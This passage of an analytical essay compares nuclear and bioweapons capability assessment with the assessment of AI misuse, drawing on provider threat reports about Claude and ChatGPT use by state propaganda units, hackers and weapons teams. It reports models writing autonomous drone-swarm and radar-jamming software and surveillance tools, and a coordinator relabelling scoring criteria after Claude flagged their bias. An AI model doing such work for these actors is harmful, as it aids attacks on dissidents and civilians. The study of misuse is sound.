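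The estimate is only as reliable as its inputs. The United States put the output of each centrifuge at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used 0.66, according to the Washington Institute. With Iran's figure, the same 5,060 centrifuges would take 18 months instead of 12. And if a bomb needs only an eighth of the IAEA's quantity, the 12-month estimate falls to six weeks.

The starting material matters as much as the machines. With a large enough stock of low-enriched uranium, ordinary reactor fuel, 5,060 centrifuges would need only 2.9 months to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, by the Wisconsin Project's figures, because about three quarters of the enrichment work is already done. The deal therefore also capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* describes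 that amount as "not nearly enough for one nuclear weapon".

The United States left the deal in 2018 and it later collapsed, but the method remained in use. Its main weakness is that it measures only the material. A country with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 still has to build a working device and find a way to deliver it, and the formula doesn't account for whether the country's engineers can do either.

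### Acquisition paths

In acquisition path analysis, the IAEA lists every technically plausible sequence of steps that would give a country one significant quantity of nuclear material in metal form. In one of its examples, the country takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors then choose the checks most likely to detect each step.

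The IAEA's analysis "does not involve judgements about a State's intention" to follow any path. Singer's formula, by contrast, multiplies capability by intent. The IAEA can leave intent out because each country has already promised by treaty to use its material only for permitted purposes, so the inspectors just need to establish where the material is. Leaving out intent also lets the agency apply the same method to friends and rivals without accusing anyone.

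In the 1990s, after the IAEA discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries under full safeguards, it began to assess each country as a whole, not just its declared sites. Inspectors now check whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct, because accurate accounts of the declared sites don't rule out undeclared ones.

### Know-how

Uranium is easier to count than know-how. It has a weight, it gives off radiation, and if 25 kilograms leave a store, they must be somewhere else. Know-how can be copied, so someone who teaches a colleague to build a bomb still knows how to build one. It can also fade, and the same person may forget much of it after ten years in another job.

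*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) divides know-how into two kinds. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, store in a file and send to a stranger. Tacit knowledge, such as a machinist's feel for a difficult metal, is what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. People mostly learn it by working alongside someone who has it.

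They found that it mattered a great deal for nuclear weapons. The physicists who started the American bomb project expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium and uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that one of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

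MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the craft. Something like this happened on a small scale in the early 2000s, when the US government tried to resume production of a foam material for its Trident missile warheads. Many of the specialists had retired, and the work ran into technical problems and rising costs.

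The best evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. An American weapons laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. They produced a credible design, so explicit knowledge was enough to design a bomb even then. But they never had to build it, and tacit knowledge matters most during building.

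This matters for AI because a model provides explicit knowledge. It can write down a procedure, adapt it and help someone work out why it failed, which may replace some of what people used to learn from a colleague. But the laboratory trial with 153 people suggested that better written help does not automatically make someone better at laboratory work.

### How management decided bioweapons programs

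Biology depends even more on tacit knowledge, because living organisms change and die in ways that metal does not. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the biological weapons programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It mainly argues that organization and management decided how far each program got, more than materials or equipment did. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains reviews of the book and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply.

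Successful work on biological weapons needed teams that stayed together, managers who let scientists share what they knew, and someone to connect the laboratories with the leaders who paid for them. The American program lacked someone to make that connection. After almost three decades it could research, produce and test the weapons, but had none that suited the military. Iraq's regime replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. South Africa's program had plenty of freedom, which its director used for personal gain.

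Secrecy added to the difficulties of building biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, but it drove the remaining programs into hiding, where scientists couldn't easily consult one another and managers chose people for loyalty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts this as a success for a treaty that many regard as ineffective.

Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, objects that the book never makes clear when a program has succeeded. In 1979 a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax. Hymans points out that the release might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the city. Yet the book describes the Soviets at that time as still struggling to make a proper weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an agent alone is not a weapon, and that a program has succeeded only when it can deliver the agent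 in a way that causes mass casualties.

That definition is reasonable for judging a program by its own goals. But Hymans has the better argument for judging the danger, because an organization can fail to meet its generals' requirements and still be able to kill a great many people.

### Aum Shinrikyo and Biopreparat

The case of Aum Shinrikyo shows that adding up an organization's resources can be misleading. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, controlled about two dozen properties there, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. An analyst who looked for money, buildings and scientists would have been alarmed.

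The program failed. Bleek explains in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult made an estimated 450 metric tons of what it hoped was a deadly toxin, but apparently nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. The virologist had little hands-on experience with bacteria, which require different skills from viruses. The cult also dismantled its facilities in 1990 for fear of a police raid and started again two years later. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that the United States was exaggerating how easy such weapons were to make in order to waste terrorists' time.

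Chemical weapons depended less on this kind of experience. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed the imprisoned cult members, said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that someone with the right training can "follow the recipe". In 1995 Aum released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

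Before that, Aum's biological attacks had probably harmed no one, so the authorities did not notice most of them. An investigator would have dismissed the cult if they had judged it by the harm it had done, and worried about the wrong weapon if they had judged it by its resources. Aum's persistence after each failure was a more useful sign. Bleek concludes that failed attacks may be a sign of more successful ones to come, but warns against generalizing from such a strange case.

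Soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which officially did civilian research and made medicines. Many of its laboratories did real science with legitimate uses. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, some scientists learned that their work was for biological weapons only after they were promoted into an inner circle.

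Biopreparat and the wider Soviet program were inefficient. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes rigid planning, political interference, scattered teams and faked results, and argues that the enormous expansion after 1972 never produced weapons based on genetically engineered agents. But the program could draw on decades of Soviet research, and some capable directors worked around the system. Eden and colleagues cite a defector who said the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria.

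The two cases differ most in continuity. Aum had money and a few trained people but kept interrupting its own work. The Soviet state wasted far more money but kept thousands of people on the task for decades. Someone who saw only its laboratories might have taken most of them for ordinary research institutes.

### Weapons software on a readiness scale

Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered weapons programs by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI provider can sometimes see a program earlier, while the program's engineers are still writing software. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes six such cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved building or designing weapons systems, and two involved procurement or intelligence.

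For one of them, a Russian drone swarm, Anthropic rated the systems by technology readiness level, a nine-level scale that NASA developed to describe how close a technology is to working in practice. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 3, they have shown that the idea can work, and at level 4, the parts work together in a laboratory. A prototype works in realistic conditions at level 6 and in its actual operating environment at level 7. At level 9, the finished system has worked in real use.

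The drone team were probably freelancers who did both civilian and military work. Starting in mid-May 2026, they used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose and attack targets, including people, without a human decision. They ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no test flight. That would put the system at around level 4 or 5, well short of a weapon. Anthropic could not verify the team's claim that it had funding from Russia's defense ministry and two state technology programs.

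The scale is helpful here because it rates what a team has demonstrated rather than what it hopes to build. The rocket team in Yemen had three programs under way, including a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometers. That goal is evidence of intent, while the evidence of capability is the one guided rocket the team test-fired, apparently without success. Anthropic has no evidence that the team put a working weapon into service, but a team that has something to launch is further along than one with only a simulation.

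A readiness level describes a device, not the people who made it. Two friends working by hand and a ministry with a factory might each have a prototype at level 6. The level also doesn't measure how much AI contributed. Anthropic notes that in its weapons development cases, the actors already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware. Claude supplied software to people who already had much of the tacit knowledge, which is probably why they could get real use out of it.

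In another case, a Chinese defense researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defenses. The researcher went through 12 versions and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic counted which weapons systems the researcher mentioned most often, but warned that the counts show the person's focus "rather than the capabilities they achieved". The 12 versions are better evidence of capability because they show sustained work, but they don't show that any military unit used the software.

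Anthropic is even more cautious about biology, where its 30-day sweep found mostly ordinary science. It reads its biology cases as evidence that states of concern have significant research programs with possible military uses and that their researchers want American models, not as evidence of an imminent attack. Arms control inspectors make the same distinction when they report on a stockpile without predicting a war.

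### Where the comparison with AI fails

The IAEA's method depends on several things that AI misuse lacks, including a unit of measurement like the kilogram. Prompts don't work as a unit, because a thousand of them may produce a working system or nothing at all. Staff-equivalents come closer, but they require guessing how many people it would have taken to do the work without AI. Inspectors also can't detect copied software by checking whether anything is missing, because copying leaves the original in place.

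AI misuse has no declared sites either. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Those states have agreements that oblige them to open certain places to inspection. Propaganda offices don't file declarations, and an AI provider sees only its own accounts. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario also ran a separate model on an internal network, where no provider could monitor it.

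An AI provider's investigators are the closest equivalent to arms inspectors. They have better access in one respect, because they can read what people type, but they can't visit a workshop or demand to see a budget. They also work for the company that sells the product, whereas IAEA inspectors answer to an international body.

Dual use, where the same thing has peaceful and military applications, is the hardest of these problems. Nuclear exporters handle it by listing specific goods, such as equipment that could make a major contribution to a bomb. Biology has no such clear boundary. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Hymans calls this "almost a post-modern parody" because it depends on whether the owner's lawyers can think of an excuse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that biology has no equivalent of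 the nuclear fuel cycle, which has recognizable stages leading to a bomb. Most of the work AI does for an adversary, such as translation, coding and report writing, is more ordinary than nuclear or biological work.

### What an analyst can still use

Acquisition path analysis carries over to AI best, at least where the path ends in a definite weapon. For a guided rocket, an analyst could list the design, software, simulation, assembly, flight tests, production and training, then work out which steps AI shortens. Listing every step also keeps the analyst from assuming that doubling the speed of one step halves the total time. Doubling Iran's centrifuges halved its breakout time because the breakout formula counts only enrichment. Suppose a rocket team needs 12 months for software and another 10 for assembly and flight tests (the figures are invented). If AI doubles the speed of the programming,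 the total falls from 22 months to 16, a cut of about a quarter.

Like Musheno's ladder, this approach works less well for a propaganda office, which has no finished weapon to work toward. No treaty defines what such an office is forbidden to do, so an analyst, unlike the IAEA, has to establish its purpose separately.

The idea of a stockpile also applies to the code, procedures and trained staff that an organization keeps after losing access to its model. As with low-enriched uranium, most of the work toward a dangerous capability is already done.

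Finally, timeliness gives providers a standard that doesn't depend on casualties. They meet it if they find the activity early enough for someone to act on it. By that standard, Anthropic found the Yemen team fairly early, but too late to take away its offline simulation toolkit.

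## Does AI add organization, or only more output?

The rocket team in Yemen had hardware and people who understood it before it started using Claude. Doubters think that in most misuse, AI similarly helps an existing group work faster and produce more without changing the group much.

### The doubters' case

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it kept seeing people "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", and that they were not getting new offensive capabilities from its models. The company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by then, so it had many cases to draw on.

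One of those networks shows what the company had in mind. The operators wrote in Chinese, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. They used ChatGPT to draft fraudulent emails and debug their tools, mostly seeking what OpenAI called "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". ChatGPT improved the tone and regional vocabulary of the emails, but it didn't supply the editing the operators lacked, and they left implausible contact details in the signatures.

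OpenAI was equally cautious about accounts linked to Chinese government bodies. Some had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media, but the company thought these uses were "individual rather than institutional". The officials may just have wanted help finishing their work on time.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar conclusion about influence operations in February 2026. Operators were using Gemini for research, writing and translation, and the group saw no evidence that any of them had successfully automated a campaign.

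Both companies have a commercial interest in finding that their products don't make attackers more dangerous. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) provide independent support in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They used more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, going back more than 15 years, to study how people there were adopting AI.

Hughes and colleagues considered two possibilities. At the high end, a "crime gang in a box" would let one person run a business that now takes several specialist groups. At the low end, chatbots would help beginners write code without changing the economics of cybercrime. In technical work, AI fell short of even the low end. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made scripts, and because they valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. Most of the people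 who benefited could already program, and they used AI where they would once have copied code from a website or looked up a cheat sheet.

This research also suggests why criminals may not need AI to organize them. Cybercrime has had a market with an elaborate division of labor since the 2000s. One group sells access to hacked systems, another rents out networks of hijacked computers, and a customer with little skill can buy both. AI that divides up the work would therefore compete with services that criminals can already hire.

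### Old methods and new departments

The companies' newer reports complicate this picture, especially for hacking. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google judged that the resulting collection "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". A suspected Chinese group gave its AI agents a memory that preserved what they learned about a target from one step to the next. In November, Google described attackers who increasingly deploy frameworks of cooperating agents.

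Google's view of influence operations changed much less. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw no breakthrough in these operations, though operators seemed to have gotten better at building tools for their own workflows.

OpenAI's newer evidence is mixed. In its June 2026 report, the Chinese team asked for code to manage its accounts, so it was trying to build a system as well as write faster. But at the Latin American research center that OpenAI reported on in October 2026, hired people did much of the writing.

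Anthropic makes the strongest claims about organization, but it agrees with the doubters about methods. None of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. In its view, the change was in who did the labor. Evidence that attackers use old methods therefore can't settle whether AI makes them better organized, since a group can gain a new capability without changing its methods.

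Even the forum research supports the doubters less than it first seems to. Hughes and colleagues found that AI was disruptive mainly in "logistics and automation", particularly running fake accounts in bulk and writing the opening messages of frauds. They also regard the boring work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. If AI lowers that barrier, it is doing organizational work. Their research also leaves out state agencies and serious organized crime, which account for many of the cases in misuse reports. It appeared in March 2026, months before Anthropic had finished disrupting the operations in its September report.

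### One operator and four lines of work

In a summary of trends, Anthropic claims that a Chinese religious affairs unit went from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. This is the boldest published claim about staffing and, if it is right, the clearest case any provider has published of AI replacing staff.

The detailed case study supports only part of this. One operator probably ran the desk, handling four lines of work at once. Claude translated and summarized sources in several languages, then drafted dossiers, "clue reports" and daily digests from internal templates. The operator also gathered people's birth dates, immigration dates and social media handles, along with floor plans of religious buildings. This is a lot of work for one person, so Anthropic's claim that Claude did the work of a team of analysts is reasonable.

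But the case study contains no earlier headcount or monthly total. In it, Anthropic compares the operator with the team such work would normally take, while in the summary it describes teams the unit actually had and no longer has. Getting a team's work from one new operator adds capacity, but cutting an existing team may only save money.

The monthly figure is also hard to reconcile with one operator. Even 2,000 a month, the lowest number that could count as "thousands", is about 91 a day over 22 working days, or one every five minutes of an eight-hour day. Nobody can check a dossier on a cardinal that quickly. Either an "investigation" is something much smaller, such as one entry in a daily digest, or the office had more people, or most of the output went unchecked. Anthropic does not define the term. It may have evidence that it chose not to publish, but until it gives figures from before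 and after, its own statement is the only support for the reduction in staff.

Better evidence of substitution comes from cases where it is clear from the logs that the operator lacked a skill. A Chinese operator tried to recruit informants in Syria without knowing Arabic. Claude translated for him or her and also played an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary, so one person had both a translator and a reviewer. Similarly, a lone consultant had Claude do the engineering for Mali's surveillance platform. AI filled particular jobs in these cases, but they are not evidence that anyone employed fewer people as a result.

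In other cases where AI appears to replace staff, it seems more to add output. An employee of a Russian state-owned broadcaster used Claude to write news tickers, captions, voiceover scripts and headlines. Anthropic compares the output of this account and three similar ones to that of a whole team of trained editorial staff. But the broadcaster already had a professional newsroom. Without Claude, it would still have editors, studios and an audience, and would presumably produce somewhat less.

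Converting AI output into an equivalent number of staff can give absurd results. Around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about 2.5 pieces per person, so the 50 tweets the Kenyan user got from Claude in one batch would count as a week's work by 20 people. But this comparison leaves out most of what the agency's staff did. They also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups and invented people to post on them, whereas the Kenyan user had Claude rewrite messages whose content was already settled.

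### Manuals and shared rules

Routines are easier to study than headcounts because they leave documents behind. The most explicit is the manual from the Chinese state security bureau, which used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad and on civil society organizations. Its system collected material from a fixed list of outlets before each report, and the reports followed a government template. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It then wrote up the procedure so the rest of the office could use it.

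Even if all of this is true, AI may not have made the bureau better organized. Governments had templates for such briefings before Claude existed. The manual is good evidence that someone wanted the routine to spread, but much weaker evidence that it did. Anthropic mentions only three accounts across three linked operations, which suggests that the bureau had one. It reports no sign of a second person following the manual, although colleagues may have shared the account or used another model.

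A municipal cyber police unit in the same group of cases offers firmer evidence of organization. It used Claude with saved sets of instructions to collect social media posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. At least one other person therefore received the results every day, and the link to a government database makes it unlikely that this was someone's private experiment.

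The best evidence of several people using the same written rules comes from the network aligned with the MEK, an Iranian opposition group. At least four people in the network worked for the group's official media. They used a shared AI agent platform, where each workspace had files of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. Anthropic found the same playbook in all the workspaces. One member had loaded the group's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse.

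A newcomer to such a network doesn't have to learn the rules, because the agent applies them. That is a gain in organization, not just speed. But people still sat on the committee that approved the content, and Anthropic could not verify how much the MEK's leaders controlled the work.

### Reports to the boss

Some operators use ChatGPT to document their work as well as to do it. In June 2025, OpenAI described a probably Chinese network, "Sneer Review", that used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk and then a performance review of the operation. The review covered timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, starting with basic instructions to log in to each account and check that it worked.

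OpenAI found that the review closely matched what the accounts were doing on social media. Few internal documents in misuse reports have been confirmed this way. The match makes the routine credible, but it doesn't show that the routine came from ChatGPT. The network was already running its accounts when someone asked for the review, and without ChatGPT the author would probably have written it in an afternoon.

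There is similar evidence about the Chinese police program. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the same user returned and asked it to polish a status report. The report covered five of the six themes in the original plan and named a hashtag that the campaign had launched. OpenAI then found that hashtag on several websites, next to memes that matched the report. The user also admitted that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. People who exaggerate to impress a superior don't usually invent that kind of setback, so the reports seem fairly reliable on this campaign, and they describe an organization that depended little on ChatGPT.

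Work reports can also describe things nobody has done yet. The Chinese team behind the data center campaign had ChatGPT edit a report about Facebook that discussed everyday personas, backup accounts, paid advertising and repeated tests of topics and formats. OpenAI took this as a sign of a more sophisticated workflow. But the campaign posts that OpenAI reproduces were on X, so it is unclear how much of the Facebook plan the team carried out.

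The Cambodian romance scammers used their reports to run the business day to day. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT produced daily lists of the victims, the staff assigned to each, and the sum the scammers hoped to extract at the end. A list that matches workers to victims is useful only to someone directing workers, so it is better evidence of management than an essay on strategy.

People at two levels of a suspected North Korean employment scheme used ChatGPT. OpenAI found that a core group used it to draft job advertisements to recruit contractors and to look into building tools for tracking applications for remote jobs. People who were probably the contractors used it to complete the applications and to ask the core group about their pay. ChatGPT was helping to coordinate a workforce spread across several countries. But the scheme existed before these accounts did, and OpenAI could not tell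 whether using ChatGPT made it work any better.

### Contracts, scores and plans

The most detailed evidence of AI in management comes from the pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking coordinator in the capital, Bangui, had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also wrote job descriptions, criteria for scoring staff, and a three-strikes procedure for firing people. The coordinator then had Claude help score the staff's articles and recommend whom to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the coordinator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

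Anyone can generate a scoring sheet, but this coordinator used it to score articles that real employees had written. Outside investigators, whose tip led Anthropic to the network, independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic does not report that anyone signed one of the contracts or lost a job over a score.

It is harder to tell how much organization Claude added. The station dates from 2017, so its managers presumably had some way of hiring and firing people before they used Claude. Anthropic concluded from the reused templates and instructions that the operators had done most of their planning offline, before they sent any prompts. Claude probably let one coordinator do personnel work that would otherwise have needed an assistant, which is a real but modest gain for a small foreign outpost.

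More of the evidence in the Iranian case comes from documents. Anthropic banned three accounts, each belonging to someone who worked in or for a state propaganda institution. Their documents included doctrine manuals, coded lists of projects, schedules for amplifying messages, a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence work with official branding, and organizational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thought that producing these would otherwise require a staffed program office.

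That comparison is odd for these institutions, because they are the kind of organization that has program offices. One is a body under Iran's culture ministry with cultural attachés abroad. Another, in Mashhad, ran what it called a content factory, with dozens of activists. Claude may have saved their staff a great deal of writing, but Anthropic does not show that they lacked people to do it. The operators were also planning for 20 languages but were producing material in only six.

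Part of the program certainly operated. Anthropic found the program's content on channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards, and public sources confirmed the roles of the leaders in Mashhad. It is still unclear whether anyone followed the manuals.

Some plans may never be carried out. The user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa and outline a campaign for Madagascar. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not find any matching real-world activity.

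### Thirteen agents in Changsha

The hacking group in Changsha, China, comes closest to a standing program that AI keeps running. Its thirteen scheduled agents downloaded material from public websites, including American military and government contract postings. Another system summarized and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report, then sent digests to a portal for distribution.

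To produce the same digests by hand, an office would need people to visit the websites, decide what mattered and write it up every day, so the AI does more than speed up the writing.

Anthropic was well placed to observe this, because a scheduled agent keeps calling the model even when no one is at the keyboard. But the company does not report how long the agents ran, how often they failed, or who read the digests. The distribution portal suggests that the digests had an audience, but it may only reflect the undergraduate operators' idea of what an intelligence agency should have.

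Having thirteen agents is also less impressive than it sounds. Programs that download web pages on a schedule are decades old, and one person can run hundreds of them. AI probably contributed most by summarizing and scoring the downloaded pages, because people used to have to do that work. Counting the agents as thirteen employees would be as misleading as counting the Kenyan tweets as 20.

Regular output can also continue after the work behind it has stopped. The fake news videos queued in Bangladesh could keep appearing for weeks after their maker lost access to Claude. The agents in Changsha were gathering new material on each run, which is better evidence of a continuing program. To judge whether the program would last, an outsider would also want to know if anyone repaired the system when a website changed.

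### A propaganda site before and after AI

All of these cases lack a proper comparison, because providers rarely see what a group was doing before it started using their models. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) at Clemson University and the University of Zurich studied a group whose earlier work was public. The group was a Russian influence operation whose website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet.

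Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September it began publishing articles rewritten by AI. The date is fairly certain because the wording suddenly became original, and one article that day included a note saying OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Wack and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC exposed it in December, and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November.

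The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This figure is conservative in one respect, because the site had slowed sharply in the two months before the switch to AI, and Wack and colleagues compared the AI period mainly with the busier months before that.

They also found a wider range of topics. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers measured the mixture with a quantity called entropy:

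H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

where p is a topic's share of the article. An article entirely about one topic scores 0. With natural logarithms, an article split 90/10 between two topics scores 0.33, and one split 80/20 scores 0.50. The average rose from 0.29 before AI to 0.45 afterward.

This measure captures range less well than it appears to, because Wack and colleagues calculated it for each article and then took the average. It shows that individual articles became more mixed in subject. A site with a thousand articles on a thousand different subjects would still score 0 if each article kept to one subject.

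Their other evidence is easier to interpret. After the switch, the site drew on Fox News and a range of Russian state media, some of which the AI translated into English. A separate model scored articles from June and October by subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The increases for guns and crime remained when the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, whose war with Hamas began in October. The mix of subjects on the site had clearly changed, though perhaps by accident.

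To test persuasion, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults in an online survey. They analyzed answers from 880 people, who rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the website's credibility. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So with AI, the site published more than twice as much with no measurable loss or gain in quality.

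Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time. They studied only one site, with no similar site that didn't use AI for comparison. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people ran DC Weekly or what it cost, which is the information that matters most for judging organization. The operators may have done more with the same staff or hired people.

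Some DC Weekly articles contained leftover notes in which the AI had scored a news story's importance and explained the score, so the operators had probably given it part of an editor's job, choosing what to run. The notes also suggest that nobody was reading the articles carefully before publication. In the months after the site was exposed, several similar sites appeared, posing as newspapers in other American cities. The organization behind DC Weekly could evidently recover, but the study can't show whether it could do so because of AI.

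### How well the evidence holds up

Routinization has the best evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both found it, in unrelated groups, and the written procedures are themselves part of the evidence. The Sneer Review accounts behaved in public as their performance review described. It is less clear that AI caused the routines, because people often had one before they asked a model to write it down. The MEK-aligned network is the best example of AI doing more than recording a routine, since its shared agents applied the rules as well as storing them.

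The evidence that AI replaced staff is uneven. Logs can show Claude translating for someone who knows no Arabic, which is solid evidence about one job. The claim that one office replaced whole teams depends on a sentence in Anthropic's summary that its case study doesn't support. The evidence for standing programs is between these two in strength. Anthropic's description of the Changsha agents is detailed enough to be believable, but only Anthropic has seen the logs, and it hasn't published the dates that would show how long the agents lasted.

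The doubters are more convincing about large institutions, which had staff, templates and supervisors long before they had chatbots, than about small groups that lack those things. Two linked surveillance units in Iran illustrate the difference. One had seven departments and offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. It used Claude to analyze posts and to build a new interface for an existing case-management system. The other, a provincial unit in Qom, used Claude as what Anthropic calls its "engineering department", and built surveillance tools that other operators later used. The Qom unit appears to have gained an engineering function that it would otherwise have had to hire people for, although Anthropic does not report how many programmers it already had.

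## Does added capacity lead to harm?

An engineering unit or a staff of hundreds does no harm until its work affects someone. The Chinese police program that targeted Sanae Takaichi is the hardest case for judging misuse by capacity, because it had a lot of capacity but its campaign in Japan reached almost nobody.

### "Cyber special operations"

The police called this work "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned about it from a single ChatGPT account, whose user was linked to Chinese law enforcement and mostly asked the model to polish status reports. The user claimed that 300 operators worked in one province and mentioned equivalent teams in others. They had thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and on more than 300 foreign platforms. The user also mentioned more than 100 tactics, from flooding conversations with irrelevant posts to stirring up quarrels among dissidents. OpenAI could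 match some of this to real activity online but could not confirm the headcount.

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help discredit Takaichi, who had criticized China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. The six-part plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, online anger about the cost of living, and accusations that Takaichi was on the far right. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign was running without its help by the end of the month.

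OpenAI found very little sign that anyone noticed the campaign. One YouTube channel posted the same video three times under different titles, and by late November no version had more than four views. Most of the campaign's posts on X and on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, got no response, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since platforms had already removed many of its accounts.

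The program's other foreign posts did little better. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

The same program also targeted individual dissidents. The user described a fake obituary for the activist Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such an obituary was spreading on the Chinese internet. The user also mentioned a website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents, which OpenAI had already found and linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024. The user claimed that operators had gotten X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers, and had created dozens of accounts imitating it. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account and that a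 search for Hui's name showed the impostors first.

Other claims were more alarming but impossible to check. The user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States, and that police inside China might make false accusations to a critic's employer or landlord.

### Two readings of the same program

Judged by the harm it did, the campaign against Takaichi was a failure, because a video with four views can't have changed many minds.

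Someone judging by capacity would point out that the campaign was only one of the program's jobs. A program like this can fail at one campaign and still have people and accounts for the next. The police launched this campaign within weeks of ChatGPT's refusal. Their first hashtag, which meant "right-wing symbiont", was slightly unnatural Japanese, and a more idiomatic version, probably from the same operators, appeared in November. One X account used to attack Takaichi that month had been used in January to insult a dissident and a human rights group.

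But the harassment of dissidents is harm as well as evidence of capacity. View counts are a poor measure of this harm, because a threat can hurt its target even if nobody else reads it. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI took these claims seriously, though three of the named targets still had active accounts at the end of November.

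The program was probably more dangerous to dissidents than to Takaichi because it had more power over them. Chinese police can visit a dissident's relatives or arrest someone who posts from inside China, but they had little to use against a Japanese politician except posts.

How much AI contributed to any of this is unknown. The user described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but the program's capacity was mostly human. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can run on their own computers. The fake obituary had circulated more than a year before either model came out. AI may have made the program faster since then, but it didn't create the program, and some of the worst conduct happened earlier.

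### Finding an audience

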